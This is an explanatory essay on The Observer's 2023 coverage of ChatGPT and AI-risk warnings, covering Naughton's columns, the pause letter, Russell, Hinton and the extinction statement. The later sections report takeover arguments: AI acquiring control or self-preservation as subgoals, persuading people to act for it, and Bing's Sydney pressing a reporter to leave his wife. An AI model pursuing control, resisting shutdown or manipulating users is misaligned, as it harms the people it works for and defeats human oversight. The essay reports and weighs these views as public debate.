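# The Observer's coverage of ChatGPT and AI doom, spring 2023

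## The newspaper, its technology columnist and the arrival of ChatGPT

In the first half of 2023 The Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, covered two connected stories. One was ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI had put on the web a few months earlier. The other was a series of public warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day escape human control or wipe out humanity. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google and began speaking publicly about the dangers. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with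 pandemics and nuclear war. John Naughton, The Observer's technology columnist, wrote about these events with a settled distrust of both the companies and the way journalists covered them.

W. S. Bourne published the first issue of the Observer in December 1791, which makes it the oldest Sunday newspaper in the world. Guardian Media Group bought it in 1993, so in 2023 it had the same owner as the Guardian, a daily, and both ultimately belonged to the Scott Trust. The two papers also shared a website, where Observer columns had Guardian addresses, so people often cite Observer articles from this period as the Guardian's. This arrangement ended in April 2025, when the news company Tortoise Media took over the Observer.

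Naughton is an Irish academic and journalist at Cambridge. He thinks his first piece for the paper appeared in 1972, and he has written a weekly column there since 1987, as he recalled on his blog, Memex, in a post of *Thursday 6 April, 2023*. Conor Cruise O'Brien, a former editor-in-chief who had also been a professor and a journalist, told him that combining the two professions meant having "a foot in both graves". In 1996 Naughton took over a programme at Wolfson College that brings working journalists to Cambridge for a term of research, a job he described in a tribute to its founder on the Memex page headed *Thursday 22 December, 2022*. He posts an extract from most of his columns on the blog, along with remarks on his reading, so it shows what he thought between columns.

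### What ChatGPT was

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with a free account could type a request in plain English and get an essay, a joke or computer code. Within a week, the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, described "a seismic shift" in many people's understanding of the technology. ChatGPT had a million users after five days. A figure of 100 million circulated early in 2023, but Willison (2023) thought a press report of 30 million after two months was much more reliable, because the larger number came from a firm that estimates web traffic from browser extensions.

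ChatGPT ran on a large language model. Engineers build such a model by machine learning, which means fitting software to data instead of writing its rules by hand. They feed the program an enormous quantity of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, based on all the text before it. Training then adjusts the program's billions of internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. To write, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. OpenAI added a further stage, in which people rated the program's replies and more training pushed it towards the kind of reply they had rated well.

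On 9 December Naughton described on his blog, Memex, a ChatGPT error that illustrates the mechanism. Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, had asked ChatGPT a question from his daughter's politics homework, whether Thomas Hobbes believed in the separation of powers. ChatGPT answered yes and added a tidy paragraph on the legislature, the executive and the judiciary. Naughton called the answer "confident-sounding baloney", since Hobbes wanted a monarch to hold absolute power and it was John Locke who wanted power divided. Thompson attributed the error to the many homework essays online that nearly always discuss the two philosophers together, so that Locke's doctrine appears close to Hobbes's name in the model's training text.

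"It predicts the next word" describes a chatbot's output, but doesn't settle what has to go on inside a program that predicts well. To guess the last line of a detective story or a proof, it helps a good deal to have followed the rest. Much of the disagreement in 2023 about what these systems might become was over how much could be inferred from next-word prediction. In February Naughton recommended an essay by David Lobina, who argued that a chatbot no more knows how to reason than a calculator knows how to add; the extract is in Naughton's Memex post of *Wednesday 15 February, 2023*. The Observer's columnists mostly took Lobina's side.

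### An older complaint about the press

Naughton had been complaining about AI coverage for years. In a column from about January 2019, which he excerpted as *Media credulity and AI hype* on Memex, he described a story that the big technology companies had crafted about themselves, in which AI would have the odd glitch but be good for humanity on balance, and nobody could stop it anyway. He described this story as one part fact and "three parts self-serving corporate cant", with some fantasy added.

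At about the same time he praised a study that quantified the complaint. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets, combining counts with a close reading of the articles. The outlets were the Telegraph, the Mail (Mail Online and the Daily Mail), the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of Wired, according to Wolfson College's *Making Robots Public* (2019), the notice for a talk that Scott Brennen gave at Naughton's own college. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or other initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was six times the share for government sources and almost twice the share for academics. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics,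 while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, bias and privacy.

These counts show who got to speak, but they don't by themselves show that reporters believed what they heard, since a journalist can cover a product launch sceptically. The evidence of credulity comes from the researchers' close reading, from which they concluded that articles often amplified the industry's claims and seldom asked whether AI was the best answer to the problem at hand. In the Reuters Institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, Brennen also offered the reporters an excuse, which was that newspapers had been cutting their specialist science and technology staff. Naughton's verdict on Brennen's summary of the problem was "That sounds just about right to me." The sample included the Guardian but not the Observer, though Naughton presumably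 did not think his own paper immune.

Naughton used nearly the same words about superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people. In another column of that period he observed that such machines had been 20 to 50 years away for as long as anyone had worried about them. He quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who worried about them about as much as he did about overpopulation on Mars. "That seems about right to me," Naughton wrote. Elsewhere he took up the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "ultra-intelligent" machine, which would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to control. Naughton said such machines would arrive later than you think. He thought history already had an example of life under them in the corporation, which had been around since about 1600. The comparison is a good joke, but it is also a real argument because it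 moves the danger from a future machine to present companies. The extracts are all on Memex, and they were four years old when ChatGPT came out.

### Two columns on one Sunday

On 11 December 2022 the Observer ran two columns about ChatGPT, one of them by Naughton. He wondered how long it would be before a program could write his column for him. He had asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump was really a narcissist and got back an equivocal paragraph about what psychologists think, which he wrote was hardly profound but at least grammatical. The program's borrowed air of authority bothered him, because he suspected that misinformation written in that tone would persuade more people than the usual sort. The next day he told his blog's readers that people trying out ChatGPT were drawing "some foolish inferences about its capabilities", and sent them to an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus,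 who thought such systems were an imminent threat to the fabric of society.

The other column was by Kenan Malik, a writer on philosophy and politics, who opened with a paragraph that ChatGPT had produced when he asked for a sceptical article in his own style. He found the prose stolid but the attempt impressive. Malik (2022), in *Mimic, Bullshitter and Machine*, the version on his own site, then made two objections, the first about ChatGPT's mistakes. It could produce claims that nine women can together have a baby in a month, that a kilo of beef is heavier than a kilo of compressed air, and that eating crushed glass is good for you. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had banned the chatbot's answers because so many looked right but were wrong.

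His second objection was that a computer manipulates symbols by rule or by statistical pattern, and nothing in the program specifies what the symbols mean. People, he argued, get meaning from living in a body among other people who think and talk. The objection resembles John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language.

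Malik's two objections, about mistakes and about meaning, are more independent than his column suggests. He said that GPT-4, the next model, would make fewer mistakes, but the objection about meaning would apply even to a chatbot that made none. We can therefore infer little from it about what such a program could do, and someone worried about AI taking over the world could accept it entirely. Malik drew the modest practical conclusion that ChatGPT would become a useful tool and that the pressing problem was a machine better than people at spreading misinformation.

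### Spreadsheet, therapist, browser

Over the following three months Naughton tried out a series of comparisons for ChatGPT, beginning with the web browser. In the heading of a Memex post on 15 December, he told readers to stand by for a year of obsessing about generative AI. He wrote that ChatGPT reminded him of 1993, when Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina released Mosaic, the first modern browser. The internet had by then been running for ten years, but hardly anyone outside the technical world knew what it was for until Mosaic showed them. He thought ChatGPT was doing the same for machine learning. Image generators had already given the public a glimpse, but in his view they were toys for people who can't draw, whereas most people have to write coherent text and find it hard.

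Four days later he mentioned spreadsheets as an example of the commonplace tool that programs like ChatGPT might become in some kinds of work. In January he turned the comparison into a column, under a headline predicting that the chatbot then causing panic would soon be "as mundane a tool as Excel". He later recalled likening ChatGPT's arrival to that of VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet, which went on sale in 1979. When an accountant changed one figure, VisiCalc updated every figure that depended on it, a job that had previously taken a pencil, an eraser and a good part of the day. Offices bought computers to run it, and after a while it came to seem ordinary.

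Naughton's best evidence for the spreadsheet view came from programmers. In February he quoted Dave Winer, a veteran developer, who had asked ChatGPT how to do something with Twitter's programming interface and got an answer in seconds that might have taken fifteen minutes to look up. Naughton said on Memex that Winer had "elegantly crystallised" his own view. Yet Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers to the same kind of question. The difference is probably that Winer could run the code and see whether it worked, while the site's moderators faced many plausible answers from people who perhaps hadn't tried them. A tool can be excellent for someone able to test its output and a nuisance to everyone else, and the homework question about Hobbes is an example of the second case.

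In early February, Naughton's column made a darker comparison, between ChatGPT and Eliza, a program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. The headline called ChatGPT an "expensive deal with the devil". In its best-known form, Eliza imitated a psychotherapist. It only searched the user's sentence for keywords and applied a stock rule to turn the sentence into a question, so that a remark about one's mother brought an invitation to say more about one's family. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find that people still confided in it. Naughton had already pointed readers to Eliza's original code in his Memex post of *Tuesday 17 January, 2023*.

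The comparison between the two machines is weak, because Eliza ran on a short script by one man and could only keep a conversation going, while ChatGPT could write working code. It is much more useful for understanding users, since it shows how little it takes for people to suppose that there is somebody in there. Naughton returned to this point on Memex on 5 April, when he objected to the word "hallucinate" for a chatbot's errors because it encourages people to think of the program as a mind that occasionally wanders. He also objected to "artificial intelligence", as a respectable name for what he called a "crude planet-heating, IP-infringing technology".

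By the middle of March Naughton sounded less sure of himself. He still thought machine learning was overhyped, and endorsed the writer Kevin Kelly's estimate that engineers had reproduced two of perhaps a dozen modes of human thought (perception and pattern matching) and had made no real progress on deductive reasoning. A botanist who read the blog had asked Microsoft's and Google's chatbots for plants native to one county in Washington State, and the answers included eight species that do not exist and one rock. But Naughton had also got an image generator running on his own phone, without connecting to any company's servers, and concluded that the technology had "escaped from its corporate masters". When the journalist Charlie Warzel reported somebody's description of the general mood as radical uncertainty, Naughton preferred "half-informed bewilderment". Warzel had ended by comparing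 the moment with Los Alamos in the 1940s, where at least people knew what they were building. Naughton commented only "Yep" in the posts gathered under Memex's *Thursday 23 March, 2023*.

Three days later the columnist returned to Mosaic, this time in the paper. His column of 26 March began with his answer to an editor who had asked Observer writers, late in 2022, what the coming year would be like. He had said it would be more like 1993 than any other year in recent history. He now used the comparison to explain why the big companies were rushing out chatbots. They had worked on the technology for years, but OpenAI, a small company funded by Microsoft, had reached the public first.

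Naughton held both comparisons at once, ChatGPT as spreadsheet and ChatGPT as browser, though they lead to different predictions. Excel changed office work and then became a routine part of it. The browser also became mundane, but on the way it took classified advertising out of newspapers and remade shopping and politics. If ChatGPT was like Excel, the panic of that winter was silly, but if it was like Mosaic, the panic might have been both misdirected and too small. Naughton probably believed that dull tools have large effects, which reconciles the two comparisons but leaves the size of the effect open.

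Both comparisons treat the technology as a tool. A spreadsheet does nothing until somebody opens it, and its successors forty years on still do recognisably the same job. Neither comparison covers a program that gets steadily better at most of what people do, or one that acts without someone at the keyboard, and those possibilities alarmed the people about to sign open letters. Naughton's next column, published on 2 April after the first of the letters was out, added another tool, Steve Jobs's "bicycle of the mind".

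## The pause letter and the Observer of 2 April 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later, a letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a halt to training anything stronger. The letter is dated 22 March, but the institute made it public on Wednesday 29 March, according to a New York Times report quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. People could evidently sign it slightly earlier, since Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) counted over 1,100 names by the night of Tuesday 28 March.

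### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. Any system that followed these rules would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, including work to make existing systems more accurate and reliable.

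The letter also listed reforms for governments to make in parallel, including new AI regulators, tracking of very large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, legal liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. A reader could support all of these without believing that machines will ever take over.

The letter said the matter was urgent because laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked whether people should let machines fill the news with propaganda, take over even the fulfilling jobs, or perhaps one day replace humans, and said unelected technology executives should not decide such things. It quoted OpenAI's view that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had come. A footnote cited human cloning and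 eugenics, among other cases, as proof that societies can stop a technology.

In another footnote, the institute cited two papers for the claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks": OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a study by researchers at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. This is more awkward, because the letter opposed leaving decisions to AI companies but relied on them for its evidence about the newest systems. Naughton had complained for years about journalists who relied on companies in the same way. The institute's claim may still have been right, but in March 2023 few people outside OpenAI and Microsoft had been able to examine GPT-4 for long.

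Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, headed the list of signatories, which also included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, three researchers from Google's DeepMind and several people from Cambridge, Naughton's own university. Gary Marcus, whose sceptical essay on ChatGPT Naughton had recommended in December, also signed, as did the economist Daron Acemoglu. In late April Naughton praised on Memex a new book about who gains from technology, evidently *Power and Progress* by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. People who thought chatbots overrated, or who cared mostly about corporate power, could therefore still want a pause.

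By 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatures. PC Gamer reported in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* that some of the early ones were fake, including those of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The institute began checking new names. On the first day OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had no comment, while a spokesperson for Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, told Fortune (2023) that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety.

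### The first week's critics

Some of the angriest responses came from researchers whose work the letter cited. The first item in its footnotes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. On 31 March its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's DAIR Institute. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations and noted that they had themselves proposed watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued that the harms are already here and come from what people and corporations do with automated systems.

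Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also reported Mitchell's remark that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". This is a good practical objection, because a moratorium needs a limit that inspectors can check, and there was no agreed measure of a model's power. The amount of computing used in training might have served as a rough measure. The letter endorsed OpenAI's suggestion of limiting how fast that amount grows, but it defined the pause only by reference to GPT-4 and gave no figure for computing.

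Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher in the footnotes, had argued that existing AI could worsen the risks of climate change and nuclear war by influencing people's decisions. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do that. If she was right, the division between present harms and existential risk that both the letter and many of its critics relied on is too neat.

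Other critics called the letter a distraction. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that its focus on hypothetical risks drew attention away from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Techdirt quoted the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as saying that the long-term concerns were valid, but that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. He and Sayash Kapoor argued in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, that misinformation, lost work and unsafe systems were real risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

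After three days, nobody could know whether the letter had distracted anyone. Its text only partly supports the charge of distraction, since the liability and auditing it called for would also apply to damage AI was already doing. But the New York Times opened its report with Musk's name and the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", and the critics were probably right that readers would remember that part of the letter.

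Critics also questioned the motives behind the letter. The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis observed in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a halt at the level of GPT-4 would stop OpenAI from advancing while its rivals, some of which employed signatories, caught up. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms in 2018, and his foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called the accusation "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Musk and a few others did have a conflict of interest, but that can hardly explain why many academics signed.

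### Russell's case for control

On Sunday 2 April Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, defended the letter in an article under the headline that AI could do people a lot of good but must be controlled. The article almost certainly ran in the Observer, on the same day as Naughton's column. Russell's research centre credits it to the Guardian, but the Guardian does not publish on Sundays, and the notes to a Vox podcast with Russell name the Observer.

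According to *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), a summary published by Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, he argued that companies had released systems with abilities beyond human capacity. He explained why hundreds of prominent researchers had responded by asking for a pause, and concluded that governments must step in if the big technology firms refused to see the risks.

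Russell explained his reasons at more length that spring on a World Economic Forum podcast. Several companies had said they were trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning machines at least as capable as people in every area. Russell argued that such machines would be more powerful than people, yet people would have to keep power over them forever. He thought it irresponsible to go ahead without knowing how to do that, and compared it to a nuclear industry that gave up on containing its reactors and generated electricity from uncontained explosions instead.

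He did not think GPT-4 was such a machine. It made things up, contradicted itself and seemed to have no consistent internal picture of the world. Its abilities exceeded people's mainly in breadth, because it had read far more than any person could. He was "not too concerned at the moment" about it going rogue and worried more about misuse. In a single morning, someone could have it read a million people's social media posts and write each of them a tailored article to weaken their support for Ukraine.

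Russell was alarmed that nobody knew how the existing systems worked inside, because engineers could not work it out from the numbers that training had adjusted. People write with aims, such as winning an election or persuading someone to marry them, and Russell argued that a program trained to imitate their writing might well acquire similar aims, because having them would help it to imitate. His example was Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. In February it told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. When Roose tried to change the subject to buying a rake, Sydney gave him some advice about rakes and then returned to his marriage. Russell conceded that there could be other explanations for Sydney's behaviour.

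He therefore saw the pause as a way to buy time. Technology was moving faster than governments, so he wanted the companies to hold back more powerful models until regulation caught up. As a first law, he suggested banning machines from passing themselves off as people. If companies replied that their systems were too hard to control, he thought regulators should respond as they would if the operator of a nuclear power station made the same excuse.

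### Naughton's bicycle

Naughton's column that Sunday was headlined "Programmers, beware: ChatGPT has ruined your magic trick". He wrote that he had wanted a respite from "the firehose of contradictory commentary", which presumably included the letter, and he found it in a 1990 interview with Steve Jobs. As a boy, Jobs had read a comparison of how much energy various species use to travel a given distance. The condor was the most efficient, and humans ranked about a third of the way down, but a human on a bicycle easily beat the condor. Jobs concluded that people build tools that amplify their abilities, and he called the computer a bicycle of the mind. Naughton added, in the extract on Memex, that three decades later we had "a mighty powerful bicycle".

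The magic trick is presumably the programmer's ability to make a machine do things by typing what looks like gibberish to everyone else. Three days before the column, Naughton had recommended a post by Steve Yegge, an experienced software engineer, who thought something historic was happening to his trade and showed ChatGPT writing good, working code from a sloppy description in English. Later in April, Naughton published a passage on Memex in which the economist Brad DeLong qualified that view. DeLong said that anything moderately complex ChatGPT wrote would probably fail at first, so its user still had to know how to plan a program and find the faults. He called it an enormous amplifier of programmers' productivity, which is what Jobs meant by a bicycle.

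Naughton's bicycle comparison suited the ChatGPT of that month well, but it assumed that a person would be steering. It therefore didn't address the worry in Russell's article, published the same day, that machines might not go where people steered them. Naughton did not offer the comparison as an answer to Russell, but anyone who read both pieces had two incompatible pictures of the technology.

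### Words, norms and goals

Naughton gave his reasons for doubt on his blog that week. On Tuesday he described asking ChatGPT for Virginia Woolf's diary entry for 19 March 1926, a day when she wrote no entry. ChatGPT's version began "Dear Diary" and explained that Clive was the husband of her sister Vanessa, whom Woolf nearly always called Nessa. Naughton compared the result to a family's Christmas newsletter and concluded that the program could not have read the diaries. This was a fair test of ChatGPT as a mimic, which it failed, but it doesn't support his conclusion. A program can have a text in its training data and still write nothing like it, especially after further training towards a bland, obliging manner.

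On Wednesday he objected to the words "hallucinate" and "artificial intelligence", starting from George Orwell's complaint that political language makes lies sound truthful. His point about "hallucinate", which he took from the Bloomberg journalist Rachel Metz, is a sensible warning about how readers picture a chatbot. His complaint about "AI" is weaker. He wrote that machine learning had "suddenly" taken the name although it has nothing to do with intelligence, but researchers have counted learning programs as AI since the 1950s. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, gave the example of a draughts program that learned to beat its own author and appeared on television in 1956. Russell added that the field calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. By that definition, a program can be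 intelligent without anything like a mind, and renaming it would not make it safer.

On Thursday Naughton recommended *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, an essay by the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, and said that its conclusion belonged in huge type on every schoolroom wall. The essay begins with the many ways a speaker can say the wrong thing, by being offensive, dishonest, irrelevant or stupid. People mostly avoid these because shared norms govern nearly every encounter, down to how we order in a restaurant. The norms also bind us. We feel shame when we're caught lying and anger when others break the rules, and a bad reputation can lose us friends and work.

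A chatbot has none of this at stake. It produces likely words, which usually follow our norms because most of the people who wrote its training text followed them. A slightly different prompt may produce a conspiracy theory, since plenty of people write those too. The chatbot will apologise for a correct answer if the user says it was wrong. Its makers can patch each failure, but there are too many to foresee. Browning and LeCun conclude that chatbots will never converse as people do "solely by saying statistically likely things".

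The word "solely" matters because ChatGPT's training already included a stage in which people rated its answers, as the essay acknowledges. The argument is also more about trust than ability. The essay calls chatbots "plenty smart" and warns against being smug about how dumb they are.

Russell did not respond to the essay, but his testimony contains a likely reply: a system need not understand people to harm them. His best example was the software that chooses what social media users see, which its designers train to get clicks. He told the senators that theory and simulations suggest it does this by gradually changing users so that their choices become easier to predict. It needs no grasp of social norms to do that. He admitted that the companies' secrecy had prevented large experiments, so the example is plausible but unproven. Browning and LeCun had just described a capable machine that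 feels no shame and has no reputation to lose, which for Russell would be a reason for alarm.

Their essay denies that chatbots have goals of their own, while Russell thought the programs might have acquired some that nobody could detect. The Sydney transcript fits both views. A program with a goal of winning Roose over would keep returning to his marriage, and so would a program that was only continuing a story in which a lovesick character had been talking for several pages. To decide between the two views, researchers would need a way to look inside the model or to test whether it pursued the same goal in very different circumstances.

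Naughton's blog has no direct comment on the pause letter between its release and 6 April, or from 17 to 28 April. The closest is a remark on 24 April about "the current bleating on the 'risks' of the technology". He was recommending an essay by Scott Galloway, a business professor, on the failure of democracies to regulate technology companies, though out of context the remark sounds like contempt for the signatories. Galloway criticised government guidance that lacked the force of law. He cited aviation as an industry that strict rules had made safe, an example Russell also used on the podcast.

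The two Observer writers of 2 April thus agreed more about regulation than about the nature of the machine. Naughton's column of 23 April was about draft rules for generative AI that China's internet regulator had published on 11 April. Its headline was a question, whether China could keep the technology under control, followed by the reply that it had "contained the internet". Russell brought up the same rules on the podcast. They required a system's output to be true, which he said no language model could guarantee, so some people read them as a ban.

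## Hinton, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement, May and June 2023

At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, who was 75, told the New York Times that he had left Google, where he had been a vice president. Two days after the interview appeared, he told a conference held by MIT Technology Review that he had left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. The Associated Press's account, Hamilton's *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (2023), said he resigned specifically to share his concerns. A later philosophical paper, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues' *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), says he left mainly so that he could criticise Google freely. That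 is probably too strong, since he told the conference that he didn't think Google had done anything wrong.

### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton had long thought that computer models were weaker than the brain. A brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons, while the technology behind ChatGPT had, by his estimate, between 500 billion and a trillion. Yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, so he suggested that the machines might have a better way of learning than we do. Copies of one model running on different computers can also share whatever any one of them learns, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it slowly to the next person.

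The count of connections is a rough guide, since a parameter in a program and a synapse in a brain may contribute quite different amounts to what each system can do. The point about copying is stronger because it follows from how computers store programs, but it applied only partly to GPT-4. Information from one user's conversation did not pass to the other copies unless OpenAI trained the model further.

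Hinton worried most about AI programs' goals. Programs lack people's built-in motives, such as finding food and staying alive, but he expected that someone would eventually give them the ability to set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a task. He noted that some versions could already do this. Because more control helps with almost any task, a capable program would quickly identify control as a useful subgoal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Swoboda and colleagues give self-preservation as another example, since a switched-off machine can't finish its task.

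The essay by Browning and LeCun that Naughton had wanted on every schoolroom wall denied that chatbots have goals of their own. Hinton's argument is compatible with that, because in it a person supplies the original goal. But it assumes a program that plans many steps ahead and acts on its plans, which ChatGPT hardly did in May 2023. Such a program would not need a body, because after reading every novel and all of Machiavelli, it could persuade someone to pull a lever it couldn't pull itself.

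Hinton also feared that people would use the technology for things such as election propaganda and robot soldiers. He thought Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to use robot soldiers against Ukrainians. He suggested an international agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hamilton pointed out that the convention had not prevented attacks with chlorine and sarin in Syria.

Hinton was pessimistic about the pause letter's central demand. He said that stopping might be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while Google had to compete with Microsoft and America with China. His one hopeful remark was that a machine takeover would be bad for everyone, so everyone ought to be able to cooperate in preventing it. Both remarks can be true, but only just, because each competitor may want all of them to stop and still gain by carrying on alone.

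On Sunday 7 May the Observer ran an essay by Naughton headlined *"A race it might be impossible to stop": how worried should we be about AI?* His weekly column, which ran separately that day, was about the drawbacks of electric cars.

### AI as a management consultant

A week later, on the Memex page headed *Wednesday 17 May, 2023*, Naughton recommended a New Yorker essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, calling it the best thing he had yet read on what generative AI would mean for most people. Chiang proposed thinking of AI as a management consultancy like McKinsey. Purdue Pharma had hired McKinsey to work out how to "turbocharge" sales of its opioid painkiller OxyContin, and social media companies similarly used machine learning to keep people on their feeds. Consultancies had also helped to make mass layoffs normal, and AI could give managers a cheap replacement for workers.

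Chiang thought one of the most valuable things a consultancy sells is an escape from blame. Managers who want to do something unpleasant can hire consultants to recommend it, then claim to be following independent advice. A company can do the same with software by saying that "the algorithm" made the decision, even though the company commissioned the algorithm. Chiang asked whether there was any way to keep AI from becoming another McKinsey as it grew more powerful, and Naughton answered "No".

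Hinton feared that machines would stop doing what their owners wanted, while Chiang was worried about obedient ones. Solving Hinton's problem would therefore not help with Chiang's, and might make it worse by giving bad employers more dependable machines. Naughton, who had once said that the corporation was already a superintelligence, unsurprisingly sympathised with Chiang.

On the same day Naughton reproduced a letter from the editor of the Irish Times. The paper had published a column, supposedly by a young immigrant, accusing Irish women of a problematic obsession with fake tan. It removed the column within about a day, after learning it was a hoax. The hoaxer had apparently used generative AI for at least part of the text and the author's photograph. Naughton expected a lot of editors to be writing such letters soon.

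### Altman asks for rules

On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that government intervention would be "critical" to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful models. He suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above a capability threshold, and offered to work with it on the safety requirements.

Naughton's column on the hearing appeared on Sunday 21 May under the headline "When the tech boys start asking for new regulations, you know something's up". In the extract on his Memex page headed *Friday 26 May, 2023*, he reversed Marx's remark that history happens first as tragedy and then as farce. He wrote that the farce had come first this time, when the head of Facebook had to explain to a senator that his company made money from advertising. The tragedy was watching senators question Altman, "the new acceptable face of the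 tech industry". One of Naughton's children had once defined tragedy for him as seeing a disaster coming and being unable to stop it. In the column, Naughton asked whether Altman's request for regulation was a ploy or a plea for help.

The case for a ploy rests on regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they should restrain. Tests and lawyers take a much larger share of a small firm's income than of OpenAI's, so a licence can keep new competitors out. Legislators who don't understand a technology also tend to ask the industry what the rules should be. In June Naughton wrote "Spot on" under an essay by Scott Galloway that made this accusation directly. On the page Naughton headed *Wednesday 5 July, 2023*, Galloway calls AI fearmongering a business strategy and quotes the antitrust scholar Tim Wu, who said licensing regimes are "the death of competition in most places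 they operate".

On the day of the hearing, Naughton wrote about a real example of a weak regulator, the Irish data protection authority. It has to police the big American technology companies for the whole European Union because their European headquarters are in Ireland. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, other European regulators routinely outvoted it to force tougher action. The writer Cory Doctorow said it ended 83% of its cases with an "amicable resolution". The authority's budget was among the top five in the EU, and Naughton suspected that the Irish government did not want to look closely because it depended on the companies' taxes.

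All this explains why Altman might have wanted licences even if AI were harmless, but it doesn't show that AI is harmless. A company that makes safe lifts would profit from a ban on cheap ones, and the cheap ones might still fall. The possibility of regulatory capture is mainly a reason to be careful about who writes the rules and where they set the threshold. A high threshold would have exempted most small firms from Altman's scheme.

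People's financial interests were a poor guide to their opinions in any case. At the end of June Naughton recommended, with "a barrowload of salt", an essay by Marc Andreessen, who had helped to write the Mosaic browser, arguing that AI would save the world. Naughton reminded readers that Andreessen's venture capital firm had a great deal at stake. Altman did too, yet he had told the senators to worry. If the same financial interest can lead one man to warn of danger and another to deny it, it is little help in judging which of them is right.

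Three days after the Altman column, Naughton praised an interview with the roboticist Rodney Brooks as an antidote to "current nonsense". Brooks argued that people mistake performance for competence. Someone who can describe a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park also knows that you can't eat a Frisbee or throw it ten miles, so we assume the same of a program that writes the same caption. Brooks said this assumption fails for language models. His argument bears directly on Hinton, who had inferred a new form of intelligence from what GPT-4 could do. But a program can be dangerous at the things it performs well, even if it lacks the broader understanding we would expect of a person.

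### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A preamble more than twice as long explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism and proposed no law, so people who disagreed on these points could all sign it.

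Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the extinction statement, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no leader of Meta signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harms that people around the world already felt. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before Covid-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, replied that the government was looking at the matter "very carefully".

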